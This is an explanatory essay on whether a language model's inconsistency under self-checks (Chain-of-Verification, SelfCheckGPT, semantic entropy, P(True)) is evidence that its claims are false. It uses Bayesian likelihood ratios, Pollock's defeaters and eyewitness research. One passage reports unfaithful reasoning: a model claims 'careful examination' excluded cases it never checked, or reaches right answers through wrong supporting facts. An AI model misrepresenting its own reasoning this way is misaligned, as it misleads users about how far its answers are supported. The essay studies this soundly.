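# Whether a language model's failure to support its own claim is evidence that the claim is false

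## How a model is asked to back up its own claim

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods as fact. A user with no reference work at hand can still ask the same model a second question and compare the answers. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT to name some politicians born in New York, and its list included Hillary Clinton. When they asked separately where Clinton was born, it answered Chicago.

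Hillary Clinton was born in Chicago, so ChatGPT was wrong to list her among politicians born in New York. Her biography establishes this, but the contradiction between ChatGPT's two answers shows only that at least one of them is false. If ChatGPT had listed a politician who was born in New York and then wrongly said that person was born in Chicago, the answers would have contradicted each other in the same way. Several methods for detecting false statements still rely on such contradictions, because they assume that false statements produce more of them than true ones do.

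A *claim* is a single factual statement that a model makes, and it is true or false whatever the model outputs later. A *self-check* questions the model about its own claim without using any other source of information. The claim passes if the model's further answers agree with it, and fails if the model contradicts it, gives details that change from one answer to another, rejects it or withdraws it.

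### What happens when a model answers

A language model learns from a very large body of text by predicting the next *token*, which is a whole word or a fragment of a few characters. After training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to show how these probabilities relate to facts. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that has processed many texts about Messi will give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", no profession is much more probable than the others. The model still has to continue the sentence, and the result reads as smoothly as the one about Messi.

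*Sampling* means picking the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called *temperature* controls how much they differ. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three continuations have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1 they keep those values. At temperature 0.1 the first one gets 99.9%, and at 0 the program always picks it. Getting the same answer repeatedly at temperature 0 therefore doesn't show that it was much more probable than the alternatives. Checks that look for disagreement between runs need a higher temperature, often 1.

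The *context* is all the text the model takes in before it produces the next token: the user's question, the earlier conversation and the model's own previous output. All of it affects the next token's probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that language models typically have no explicit way to distinguish their own tokens from tokens somebody else supplied. A false claim in an earlier answer therefore affects the next answer much as a statement from the user would. A fresh session containing only the new question removes that influence, and the methods below differ in whether they use one.

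### Correct, grounded, consistent

A claim is *correct* if it agrees with the facts, *grounded* if it has a basis in the model's training data (whether or not that data is right), and *consistent* if it agrees with the model's other answers. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between correct and grounded claims with the popular belief that people use only 10% of their brains. If the training data presents this belief as true, a model that repeats it is making a grounded claim. The claim is still false, since brain mapping indicates that every region has a function and is in use nearly all the time. The model could also give the same figure on every run, which would make the false claim consistent as well.

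An *invented claim* has no basis in the training data. It is commonly called a hallucination, though many writers use that word for any false output. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) prefer "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, that is, they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They distinguish these from answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained the error. Invented claims are usually false, but a model can make up a paper title that happens to exist. Agrawal and colleagues found this to be quite rare.

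Of the three properties, a self-check can observe only consistency, which can be tested by asking the model more questions. Checking whether a claim is correct takes evidence from the world, and checking whether it is grounded would take the training data. Agrawal and colleagues had no access to that data, so they searched the web for exact titles instead. Consistency can mean that a model's repeated answers to one question agree, or that its judgement of a text agrees with its production of that text. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures the latter by having a model generate something to meet a criterion, then asking the model in a second call whether the output meets it.

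### Direct and indirect questions

In the simplest self-check, the experimenter asks the model whether its claim is true. Agrawal and colleagues did this with titles of computer-science books and articles that the models had produced. They asked the model whether each work existed, using one of three wordings. The first was a direct question, the second mentioned that a language model or an assistant had generated the reference, and the third also showed other references for comparison. The model answered ten times at temperature 1, and the score was the share of replies that contained "yes". Empty or unusable replies counted as "no". A title fails if its score falls below a threshold that the experimenter sets. A stricter threshold fails more of the invented titles but also more of the real ones, and every self-check that produces a score has this trade-off.

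A yes/no question is a weak check because it repeats the claim to the model. Dhuliawala and colleagues show this with ChatGPT. It correctly answered 29 July 1957 to an open question about when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then said in the same reply that he was born at a hospital in Washington, D.C.

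Another form of direct questioning is the *challenge*, a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" that expresses doubt but offers no evidence. It normally comes in the same conversation, so the model's context holds both the claim and the user's doubt. The claim fails the challenge if the model withdraws it or changes its answer.

Indirect questions ask for a detail that goes with the claim. The method comes from police interviewing, where detectives question witnesses separately and in open terms. Witnesses can easily agree that a suspect held a gun in the right hand if the question suggests it, but they are less likely to agree by chance if each has to describe what the suspect was holding. In three independent sessions, Agrawal and colleagues give the model a paper's title and ask who wrote it. The same model then rates the overlap between each pair of author lists from 0 to 100%. The average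 rating is the score, and a low score counts as a failure to support the claim.

One of their examples is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model said yes when asked whether such a paper exists. When asked who wrote it, the model named Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein in one session, and Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another, an overlap of zero. A reply that lists no authors, such as a statement that the model could find no such reference, also scores zero. The method therefore treats a model that gives no details the same as one that gives conflicting details.

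The indirect question tests whether the model can name the work's authors, but the model's claim was that the work exists. Failing the question counts against that claim only to the extent that a model with some basis for giving the title would normally have one for naming the authors too.

### Chain-of-Verification

Chain-of-Verification, the method of Dhuliawala and colleagues, turns this kind of questioning into a routine that the model carries out on its own answer. It has four steps:

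1. The model drafts an answer to the user's request.
2. It reads the request and the draft, and writes questions that test the facts in the draft. If the draft dates the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848, a suitable question is when the war started and ended.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It receives the draft together with the questions and answers, and writes a revised version.

A claim fails when the answer to its question conflicts with the draft. In the New York example, the revision drops Clinton and Michael Bloomberg, whose birthplace the model gave as Boston. The basic version produces no separate record of the failure, because the model compares the answers with the draft while writing the revision. A variant called factor+revise adds a prompt for each fact, in which the model labels the fact consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent with the answer. The prompts for these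 last stages introduce the answers with the words "From another source", although the answers come from the same model.

Asking a model a second round of questions to check its draft might help because models often do better on short, separate questions than on long answers. One test using Wikidata, a public database of facts, asked for people of a given profession born in a given city. Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, while the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. The two figures measure slightly different things, since one counts names that belong on a list and the other counts correct answers to questions, but the gap is wide enough to make the second round worthwhile.

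The results depended on how the model answered the questions in the third step. In the *joint* version, the model writes and answers the questions in response to a single prompt, with the draft still in the context. In the *two-step* version, it answers all the questions together in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. The *factored* version gives each question its own prompt, so neither the draft nor the other answers can influence the response.

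The comparison of question forms used a task called Wiki-Category, which has 55 requests for lists, such as Mexican animated horror films or orchids endemic to Vietnam. The model was Llama 65B, which Meta released in 2023. Precision, the share of items in the final list that belong there, was 0.12 without any checking.

| Form of the checking question | Draft still in context (joint) | Each question answered separately (factored) |
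|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, from a fixed template | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Open questions did no better than yes/no questions while the draft was in view, but they did better once it was removed. A likely explanation for both results is that a model tends to repeat or affirm what its context contains, and a yes/no question puts the claim back into the context even after the draft is gone. The numbers are weak support, however. In the main factored run, the final lists held about two names per request, or some 110 in all, so the gap between 0.19 and 0.22 is only three or four names.

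The Llama 65B results are also dated, since that model is far behind current ones, and mainly the design has lasted. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) adapts Chain-of-Verification to mathematical reasoning and uses the factored version because it keeps the model from repeating its original reasoning. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to follow a similar routine. The model answers, writes and answers a probing question, answers the original question again with that exchange in its context, and judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it declines to answer.

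The original routine can give recent models almost no gain. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, ran it on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The share of wrong answers among the molecular formulas the models committed to fell from 21.7% to 18.8%. For space groups, which classify crystals by symmetry, it rose from 5.8% to 6.0%. They attribute this to the model's lack of a reference value, which it cannot supply however many questions it generates.

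### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Some self-checks run the original request again and measure how much the answers vary. Manakul and colleagues generate one main answer at temperature 0 and then 20 more at temperature 1. In one version of their method, a language model judges whether each of the 20 samples supports each sentence of the main answer. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1, and anything else as 0.5. A sentence's score is the average over the 20 samples, and a high score counts as a failure to support the sentence.

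Farquhar and colleagues measure how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning. They draw ten answers and group them by meaning, because counting different sentences would find disagreement where only the wording differs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France. Another language model, GPT-3.5 in most of their experiments, judges whether one answer implies the other, but not which answer is right.

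The *semantic entropy* of a question x is then

SE(x) = − Σ P(c | x) · log P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the probability that the model's answer has the meaning c. The full method calculates this probability from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. Where a company does not disclose those, a simpler version counts answers, so that a group with six of the ten gets 0.6.

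In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes answered KRAS G12C, a mutated form of a protein, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Suppose it answers G12C six times out of ten and G12D four times. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is −0.6 · log 0.6 − 0.4 · log 0.4, or about 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and about 2.30 if each had a different one. The model fails the check when the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

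This score is calculated once per question, so every answer to the question shares it. In the sotorasib example, a user who received G12C and a user who received G12D would both get 0.67, and any cutoff would accept both claims or reject both, although only G12C is true. The sentence score of Manakul and colleagues is calculated for each claim. With the same ten answers as samples, four would contradict G12C and six would contradict G12D, for scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The lower score favours the true claim here, but only because the right answer was more frequent in the samples.

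Farquhar and colleagues break longer texts into separate factual claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim could answer, and the original model gives three new answers to each question. The researchers calculate the entropy over these answers plus the original claim, then average it over the questions. The questions are needed because regenerated sentences can differ without contradicting each other. In a biography, for example, one run might continue with the person's family and the next with their profession.

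### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues read a model's verdict from its probabilities. The model first answers a question. It then receives a new prompt with the question, the proposed answer, and a choice between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A) True". A claim fails if P(True) falls below a threshold, naturally 0.5. This method resembles the direct yes/no question but uses a single probability instead of a count of repeated replies.

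A variant first shows the model five of its own sampled answers, labelled as brainstormed ideas, and then asks about one of them. If the question is who was the third president of the United States, the five answers might be James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington, and Thomas Jefferson twice. This method markedly improved the model's judgements on short-answer tasks. It also makes repeated sampling part of the check, because the model can use how often each answer came up.

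Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically near 50% and poorly predicted how often the answers were right. The paper suggests that a model struggles to judge its own answers because they lie close to the line it draws between valid and invalid answers, or because it is overconfident about them. The remedy was to add up to 20 solved examples to the prompt, each with the correct verdict. Those verdicts come from outside the model, so this version is no longer a pure self-check, although they concern other questions and not the claim being checked. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) varies the languages of the question, the answer and the checking prompt independently, where earlier work had changed all of them at once.

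### Four possible outcomes

Whatever the method, the claim is true or false and the check ends in a pass or a failure, which makes four possible outcomes.

New samples from a model can support a true claim and fail to support a false one. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B which European country has fado as its national music, and each new sample agreed with its first answer, Portugal. The same model described the protein STARD10 as a regulator of a cell-growth pathway, but new samples connected it with the cell's skeleton, the exchange of genetic material and fat metabolism. The reference answer is that STARD10 transfers lipids.

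A true claim can also fail a check. Dhuliawala and colleagues give an example, though they don't present it as one. To illustrate the cross-check in factor+revise, they use a draft that mentions the United States' annexation of Texas in 1845. The checking question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, the answer is 1836, and the cross-check is supposed to report an inconsistency. Both dates are correct, but the question asks about a different event from the one in the claim.

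Finally, a false claim can pass. The 10% figure would pass if a model had learned it well enough to repeat it in every session.

Developers who already have the right answers can tell when a self-check gives a misleading result. When Altinisik and colleagues build training examples for their self-checking model, they keep only the cases in which a correct first answer came out as consistent or an incorrect one as inconsistent. They discard the true claims that failed and the false claims that passed, because these would give the model conflicting signals. A user who sees only whether a claim passed or failed, and has to infer whether it is true, cannot identify these cases.

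## How far a failed check should lower confidence in a claim

How much a failed check should lower confidence in a claim depends on how probable the claim was beforehand and how much more often false claims fail the check than true ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The rule is easiest to use with odds. If the odds are 5 to 1 that a claim is false, then among many claims like it there are five false ones for every true one, and about 17% are true. Write F for "the claim is false" and T for "the claim is true". The probability that a claim is false, given that it failed the check, is

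P(F | fail) = P(fail | F) · P(F) / P(fail)

and the formula for a true claim has T in place of F. Dividing the first formula by the second cancels P(fail), which leaves

P(F | fail) / P(T | fail) = [P(F) / P(T)] × [P(fail | F) / P(fail | T)]

The left-hand side is the odds after the failed check that the claim is false. The first bracket is the same odds before the check. The second bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often false claims fail the check divided by how often true claims fail it.

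A failed check is evidence that a claim is false if, and only if, false claims fail the check more often than true ones. The likelihood ratio is the failure rate among false claims divided by the failure rate among true claims. A failure raises the odds that the claim is false if this ratio is above 1, leaves them unchanged if it is exactly 1, and lowers them if it is below 1.

How far a failed check should lower confidence in a claim depends on the failure rate among false claims divided by the failure rate among true claims. If 90% of both fail, the ratio is 1 and a failure should not change confidence in the claim. A failure is much more informative if 20% of false claims fail but only 1% of true claims do, since the ratio is then 20. Measuring either rate requires a set of claims already known to be true or false by other means, so a user with only the chat window has to rely on published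 tests.

### A worked example

The Wikidata test of Chain-of-Verification provides usable counts. In this test, Llama 65B listed people born in a given city, then checked and revised its lists. The table shows averages over Dhuliawala and colleagues' 56 questions for the two-step version, in which the model answers the checking questions without seeing its draft. The table counts every name that disappeared from a list during revision as one that failed its check.

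| | True names | False names |
|---|---|---|
| In the draft | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| In the revised list | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Removed | 0.21 | 2.27 |
| Share removed | 36% | 77% |

The paper gives the first two rows. The other two rows and the figures below are not in the paper but are calculated from its counts. Dividing the share of false names removed by the share of true names removed gives a likelihood ratio of 2.16. The odds that a name in the draft was false were 5 to 1 before the check and 5 × 2.16, or about 10.8 to 1, after a failed check. A removed name was therefore about 8.5% likely to be true, compared with 17% before the check.

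The filter worked well on these drafts, removing about eleven false names for each true one, mainly because so many of the names were false. At the same removal rates, a list of 100 names of which 90 were true would lose 32 true names and about 8 false ones, so roughly four out of five removals would be mistakes. The next table shows how the starting probability affects the result, with a ratio of 10 for comparison.

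| Probability that the claim is true before the check | After a failure, ratio 2.16 | After a failure, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 8.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 32% | 9% |
| 90% | 81% | 47% |
| 99% | 98% | 91% |

A claim that starts at 90% ends near 81%. Bringing it down to even odds would take a ratio of 9, and a claim that starts at 99% would need a ratio of 99.

The removal rates are approximate, because the model rewrites the list instead of striking out individual names. It can drop a name that passed, keep one that failed, or add a name that was not in the draft, and the counts show only the net change. If the revisions added some true names, more than 36% of the original true names were removed, and the actual ratio is lower than 2.2. Added false names would make the actual ratio higher.

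The sample is also small. The 56 drafts contained about 33 true names, and about 12 of those disappeared. A 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 33 runs from roughly 22% to 53%, so the ratio would range from 1.4 to 3.5 even if the figure for false names were exact.

Other versions of the method have similar likelihood ratios on these questions, at 2.2 for the joint version and 2.1 for the factored one. On the harder Wiki-Category lists, the joint version's ratio is about 1.3 and the factored version's is about 11, although the figure of 11 rests on a net loss of only two true names out of thirty. A likelihood ratio describes one model answering one kind of question under one kind of check. The 2.2 figure comes from a 2023 model listing people by birthplace, so applying it to a claim that starts at 90% only illustrates the arithmetic.

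A second failed check would multiply the odds that the claim is false again if it were independent of the first. The checks are independent if, among true claims and among false ones, failing one makes failing the other no more likely. Two independent failures, each multiplying those odds by 2.16, would lower confidence in a claim from 90% to about 66%. But when the same model answers both times, whatever caused it to fail the first check may well cause it to fail the second, and the second failure should then lower confidence less.

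### What a contradiction proves

A contradiction does not show which of the two answers is false. Although the checking question is narrower and the model answers it separately, that answer can also be wrong. In the Wikidata test of Dhuliawala and colleagues, Llama 65B answered only about 70% of the checking questions correctly, so false checking answers may be why some of the true names were dropped from the drafts.

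The likelihood ratio depends closely on this error rate, as a simple calculation shows. Let q be the probability that the model answers the checking question correctly, and suppose q is the same whether the claim is true or false. A true claim fails the check whenever the answer is wrong, which has probability 1 − q. A false claim fails whenever the answer is right, which has probability q, and also when the answer is wrong in a different way from the claim. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least q/(1 − q).

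If the model answers 70% of the checking questions correctly (q = 0.7), true claims should fail 30% of the time and false claims at least 70%, so failure is at least 2.3 times as likely for a false claim as for a true one. The removal rates in the Wikidata test, 36% for true claims and 77% for false ones, are fairly close to this, although q is unlikely to be the same for famous and obscure people. If q were 0.9, the ratio would be at least 9.

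A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so for these questions the ratio is exactly q/(1 − q). It drops below 1 if the model gets the checking question wrong more often than right. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found such questions by asking models to compare the same two things in both orders. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ten times whether Deir Huwayt is south of Qabu Shamsiyah, and ten times whether Qabu Shamsiyah is south of Deir Huwayt. Both places are little known. One correct answer is yes and the other is no. Gemini was correct eight times on the first question and three times on the second.

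Suppose a user gets one answer to each question, drawn at random from these.

| | Second answer correct | Second answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 24% (consistent) | 56% (contradictory) |
| First answer wrong | 6% (contradictory) | 14% (consistent) |

The two answers contradict each other 62% of the time, and in 90% of those cases the first answer is correct. If the first answer is the claim and the second question is the check, true claims fail 70% of the time and false claims 30%. The likelihood ratio is 0.43, so a failed check should *raise* confidence in the claim from 80% to 90%. If the second answer is the claim and the first question is the check, the ratio is 4, so a failure should lower confidence from 30% to about 10%. A user who sees one answer to each question cannot tell which question Gemini answers more accurately.

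Cases this lopsided are uncommon. Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs and looked for those where accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two orders and the errors followed a general bias towards yes or no. The share was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, the highest of the models tested, 6.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with limited extended thinking.

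When the two questions are exact opposites, one of two contradictory answers has to be right, but with an open question every answer may be wrong. The same researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with extended thinking) five times when the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran* came out. It answered 1987 twice, 2008 once, 2008–2009 once and 2013 once. These answers cannot all be right, and possibly none is.

### Evidence against a claim and loss of a reason to believe it

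A failed check can give someone a reason to think the claim is false, or it can take away their reason for thinking it true. The philosopher John Pollock separates these two effects in *Defeasible Reasoning*. He calls new information a defeater if it overturns a conclusion that was reasonable to hold. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to deny the conclusion. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, but it is not a reason to think the conclusion false.

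In his example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells them that some are not, which rebuts the conclusion. Simon, whom they trust, warns them that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's warning is no evidence about the colour of swans, since Herbert could be incompetent and still be right by accident. But the listener can no longer treat Herbert's word as a reason to believe in swans of other colours.

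A model's statement is a reason to believe a claim to the extent that the model is usually right about such things. When ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York and later gave her birthplace as Chicago, the later answer was a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the earlier claim was false, and it was as strong as ChatGPT is reliable about birthplaces. If a model instead names different authors for the same paper each time, none of the lists is a reason to think that the paper does not exist, but together they suggest that the model had no basis for the title. The model's statement is then a weaker reason to believe that the paper exists.

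Once a failed check has fully undercut a model's statement, the claim should return to the probability it would have had without that statement. For the claim that Paris is the capital of France, this changes almost nothing, because the user has many other reasons to believe it. For the answer to an obscure yes/no question, the probability may return to about 50%. For the exact title of an academic paper, it becomes very low, because only a tiny fraction of plausible titles belong to real papers. In that case, losing the model's support lowers confidence nearly as much as direct evidence against the claim would. A rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the claim is false, can lower the probability below this starting point, but undercutting can't.

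Pollock also considers two sources that rebut each other. Jones and Smith come into a windowless room. Jones reports that it is raining, Smith reports that it isn't, and the people inside consider both reliable. Pollock argues that, with no other evidence, they should form no belief about the weather. Bayes' rule gives the same result for a yes/no question. If the claim and the later answer are each correct with probability q and their errors are independent, the prior odds that the claim is false are (1 − q)/q and the likelihood ratio is q/(1 − q). Their product is 1, so the claim has a 50% chance of being true, however reliable the model is.

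In *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, Casullo (2018) defends Pollock against Scott Sturgeon, who argues that an undercutting defeater weakens a belief only if the person also has a belief about what the original belief is based on. If Sturgeon is right, evidence that a model invents paper titles would not weaken the belief of someone who remembers a title but has forgotten that it came from a model. The dispute makes little difference to a user who has just read the claim in a chat and knows it came from a model.

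### When a supporting statement fails

A check may expose a mistake in a model's reasons for a claim even though the claim is true. Arcuschin and colleagues asked GPT-4o ten times whether Zhao E died earlier than Bernard degli Uberti, an Italian cardinal who died in 1133. It correctly said yes every time, and described Zhao E as a woman of China's Eastern Han dynasty, which ended in 220. When they reversed the question, seven of the ten replies described her as somebody else, usually a 12th-century poet. Overall, seven of the ten replies still reached the right conclusion, including one that said she was a poet who died in 1131, two years before Bernard. A check on Zhao E's dates would have found a contradiction, although the claim that she died first was true.

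The same thing happens in mathematics. In another part of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It correctly answered that only n = 1 works. To rule out larger values, it tried one set of numbers for n = 2, found that they did not fit, and wrote that a careful examination had excluded the rest. In a separate chat, the same model judged that step invalid. A reader who had only that argument no longer has a good reason to accept the answer, but the model's verdict is not evidence that some larger n works.

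For this part of the study, the researchers kept only solutions with a correct final answer, so every invalid step they found led to a true conclusion. Their sample can't show how often invalid steps come with wrong answers. In ordinary use, invalid steps and wrong answers presumably occur together more often than they would by chance. If so, a failed supporting statement still counts somewhat against the conclusion.

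### What research on human witnesses found

Courts have long treated inconsistency as a sign of unreliability. Fisher, Vrij and Leins (2013) note in *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception* that inconsistency is the reason people cite most often for discrediting others. Psychologists test this belief by showing people an event and questioning them about it twice. Because the psychologists know what happened, they can measure how accurate each kind of inconsistent detail is.

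In *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, Krix, Sauerland and colleagues (2015) showed 84 German police students a two-minute film of a wallet theft. The students described it about half an hour later and again after a week. The researchers also asked 81 Dutch police detectives, who averaged almost 20 years' experience, to estimate how accurate the descriptions were.

| Kind of detail | Actually correct | Detectives' estimate |
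|---|---|---|
| Same in both accounts | 92% | 55% |
| Only in the first account | 86% | 38% |
| Only in the second account | 86% | 29% |
| Contradicted (second version) | 40% | 25% |

New details were almost as accurate as those the witnesses repeated, although the detectives thought them nearly as suspect as contradictions. About 86% of all details in the second account were correct, compared with 40% of those that contradicted the first account. That drop corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 9, so a contradiction was strong evidence against the second version. The ratio was about 1 for details that appeared only in the second account, so being new was no evidence against them. The study does not give these ratios, and the figures are rough because they come from averages over witnesses.

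Contradictions were also rare, at 3.4% of the details in the second account. Detectives who had not yet taken a course unit on witness interviews guessed 19%, and those who had taken it guessed 30%.

An earlier experiment by Gilbert and Fisher produced a similar ranking. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* (Dianiska and Meissner, 2023) reports its accuracy as 95% for repeated details, 93% for dropped ones, 87% for added ones and 49% for contradictory ones. Fisher and colleagues explain that the last figure cannot exceed 50% because it averages the two versions of each detail, at least one of which must be wrong. One version alone can still be right more than half the time. When Gemini contradicted itself about Deir Huwayt, its first answer was right 90% of the time and its second 10%.

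Dropped and added details are not always so reliable. Stanley and Benjamin (2016), in *That's not what you said the first time*, had students memorise 60 drawings of simple objects and list them from memory on several tests. Items listed on both of the first two tests were correct 91% of the time, compared with 73% for items listed only on the first and 72% for items listed only on the second. Recalling a list of objects is less like giving testimony than recalling a filmed theft is, but it is easier to score because nobody has to decide what counts as a detail.

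Lawyers often use one contradiction to attack a witness's whole account. Fisher and colleagues argue against this because they think people remember the parts of an event almost independently. In their experiments, the correlation between witnesses' inconsistency and their inaccuracy ranged from 0 to 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Are Two Interviews Better Than One* also found a correlation of only 0.16 between consistency and overall accuracy.

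Other results give the lawyers some support. Krix and colleagues found that witnesses who contradicted themselves more were also less accurate in the rest of their statements, with a correlation of −0.32. In Stanley and Benjamin's memory tests, students with more inconsistent items were less accurate even on the items they repeated. That correlation was −0.76 in the first experiment but weakened to −0.30 without a few extreme cases. One contradiction is therefore much stronger evidence about the detail in question than about everything else. CREST's guide for investigators, *When does inconsistency matter*, advises them to find out why an account changed before judging all of it.

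All of these witnesses were trying to tell the truth. Liars can prepare a story and repeat it, and in ordinary interviews adult liars have often been as consistent as truth-tellers. Dianiska and Meissner describe an experiment in which people reported on a room twice, in words or as a sketch. Liars contradicted themselves more than truth-tellers did, and were even less consistent when the second report took a different form from the first.

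The findings on honest witnesses suggest that self-checks for language models should record missing details separately from contradictory ones. The author-list check of Agrawal and colleagues scores both as zero. If the two have different likelihood ratios for models, as they do for witnesses, a shared score overstates how much missing details count against a claim and understates how much contradictions do.

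The witness percentages do not carry over to models, because the witnesses' statements were far more accurate to begin with. The police students had all seen the theft, and 86% of what they wrote a week later was correct, compared with only 17% of the names in Llama 65B's drafts. If the witnesses' ratio of 9 applied to those names, a name that failed its check would have about a 2% chance of being true, whereas the details that witnesses contradicted were still right 40% of the time.

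## Why invented claims fall apart under questioning

When a model has learned nothing about the answer to a question, such as what John Smith's profession is, it spreads its probability over many plausible answers, so separate samples tend to differ. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason a model's samples agree less when its answer is invented.

Suppose a model has made up a paper title and, each time it is asked in a new session who wrote the paper, is equally likely to give any of four author lists. Whatever list it gives in the first session, it has a 1/4 chance of repeating it in the second and another 1/4 chance in the third, so all three answers agree only 1 time in 16. With a fourth session, the chance that all the answers agree falls to 1 in 64.

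Suppose the paper is real and the model gives the right list 95% of the time. All three answers agree about 86% of the time. If a title fails whenever the three lists are not identical, invented titles fail 94% of the time and real ones 14%, a likelihood ratio of about 6.6. The ratio is lower if the model is more likely to give one of the made-up lists than the others. If it gives the four made-up lists with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the three answers agree 35% of the time and the ratio drops to 4.6.

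Invented answers also agree less often when a question has more plausible answers. If a model is evenly split on a yes/no question, three samples all agree 1 time in 4, but if it is evenly split among 365 birthdays, they all agree about 1 time in 133,000. Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* reports that researchers asked a chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and got three different dates, all wrong.

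### Why error-free training data still leads to errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that a model can be expected to produce false statements even if its training data contains none. Their argument connects generating statements with judging them. They imagine a test that mixes valid statements and errors half and half. The valid ones come from the same distribution as the training data, and the errors come evenly from all the plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the judge, because its own probabilities supply a verdict: a statement counts as valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem is

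err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's generated statements that are errors, err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the share of the test that the model misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability of those statements in the training distribution.

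The factor of 2 comes from errors that the model misjudges as valid. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Valid statements that the model misjudges as errors lead to false output less directly. If δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid statements below the threshold each have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

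The theorem requires a finite set of plausible statements and a training distribution with no errors. It holds for any model but implies little unless errors far outnumber valid statements and δ is small. Kalai and colleagues expect a small δ after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model only learns to predict text. If δ were not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to make such improvements.

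The number of errors to expect from a model depends on how well it can tell valid statements from invalid ones. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model that has never processed a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the training data itself. In their simplified setting, every question has one correct answer, drawn evenly at random and independently of the other questions. The training data consists of N examples, each of which gives the correct answer or abstains. The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions that the data answers exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

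err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday, and "min" takes the smallest such number over all questions. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms are large for small datasets. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

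The bound depends on facts the model has processed once, even though the model could have memorised them, because the singleton rate estimates how much the data lacks. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

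In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues also show that a learner can get close to this minimum. Their learner memorises every answer in its data. When the data doesn't answer a question, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise guesses at random, with equal probability, from all the candidate answers. Its errors would be very unstable, because two of its guesses at an unknown birthday would match only 1 time in 365.

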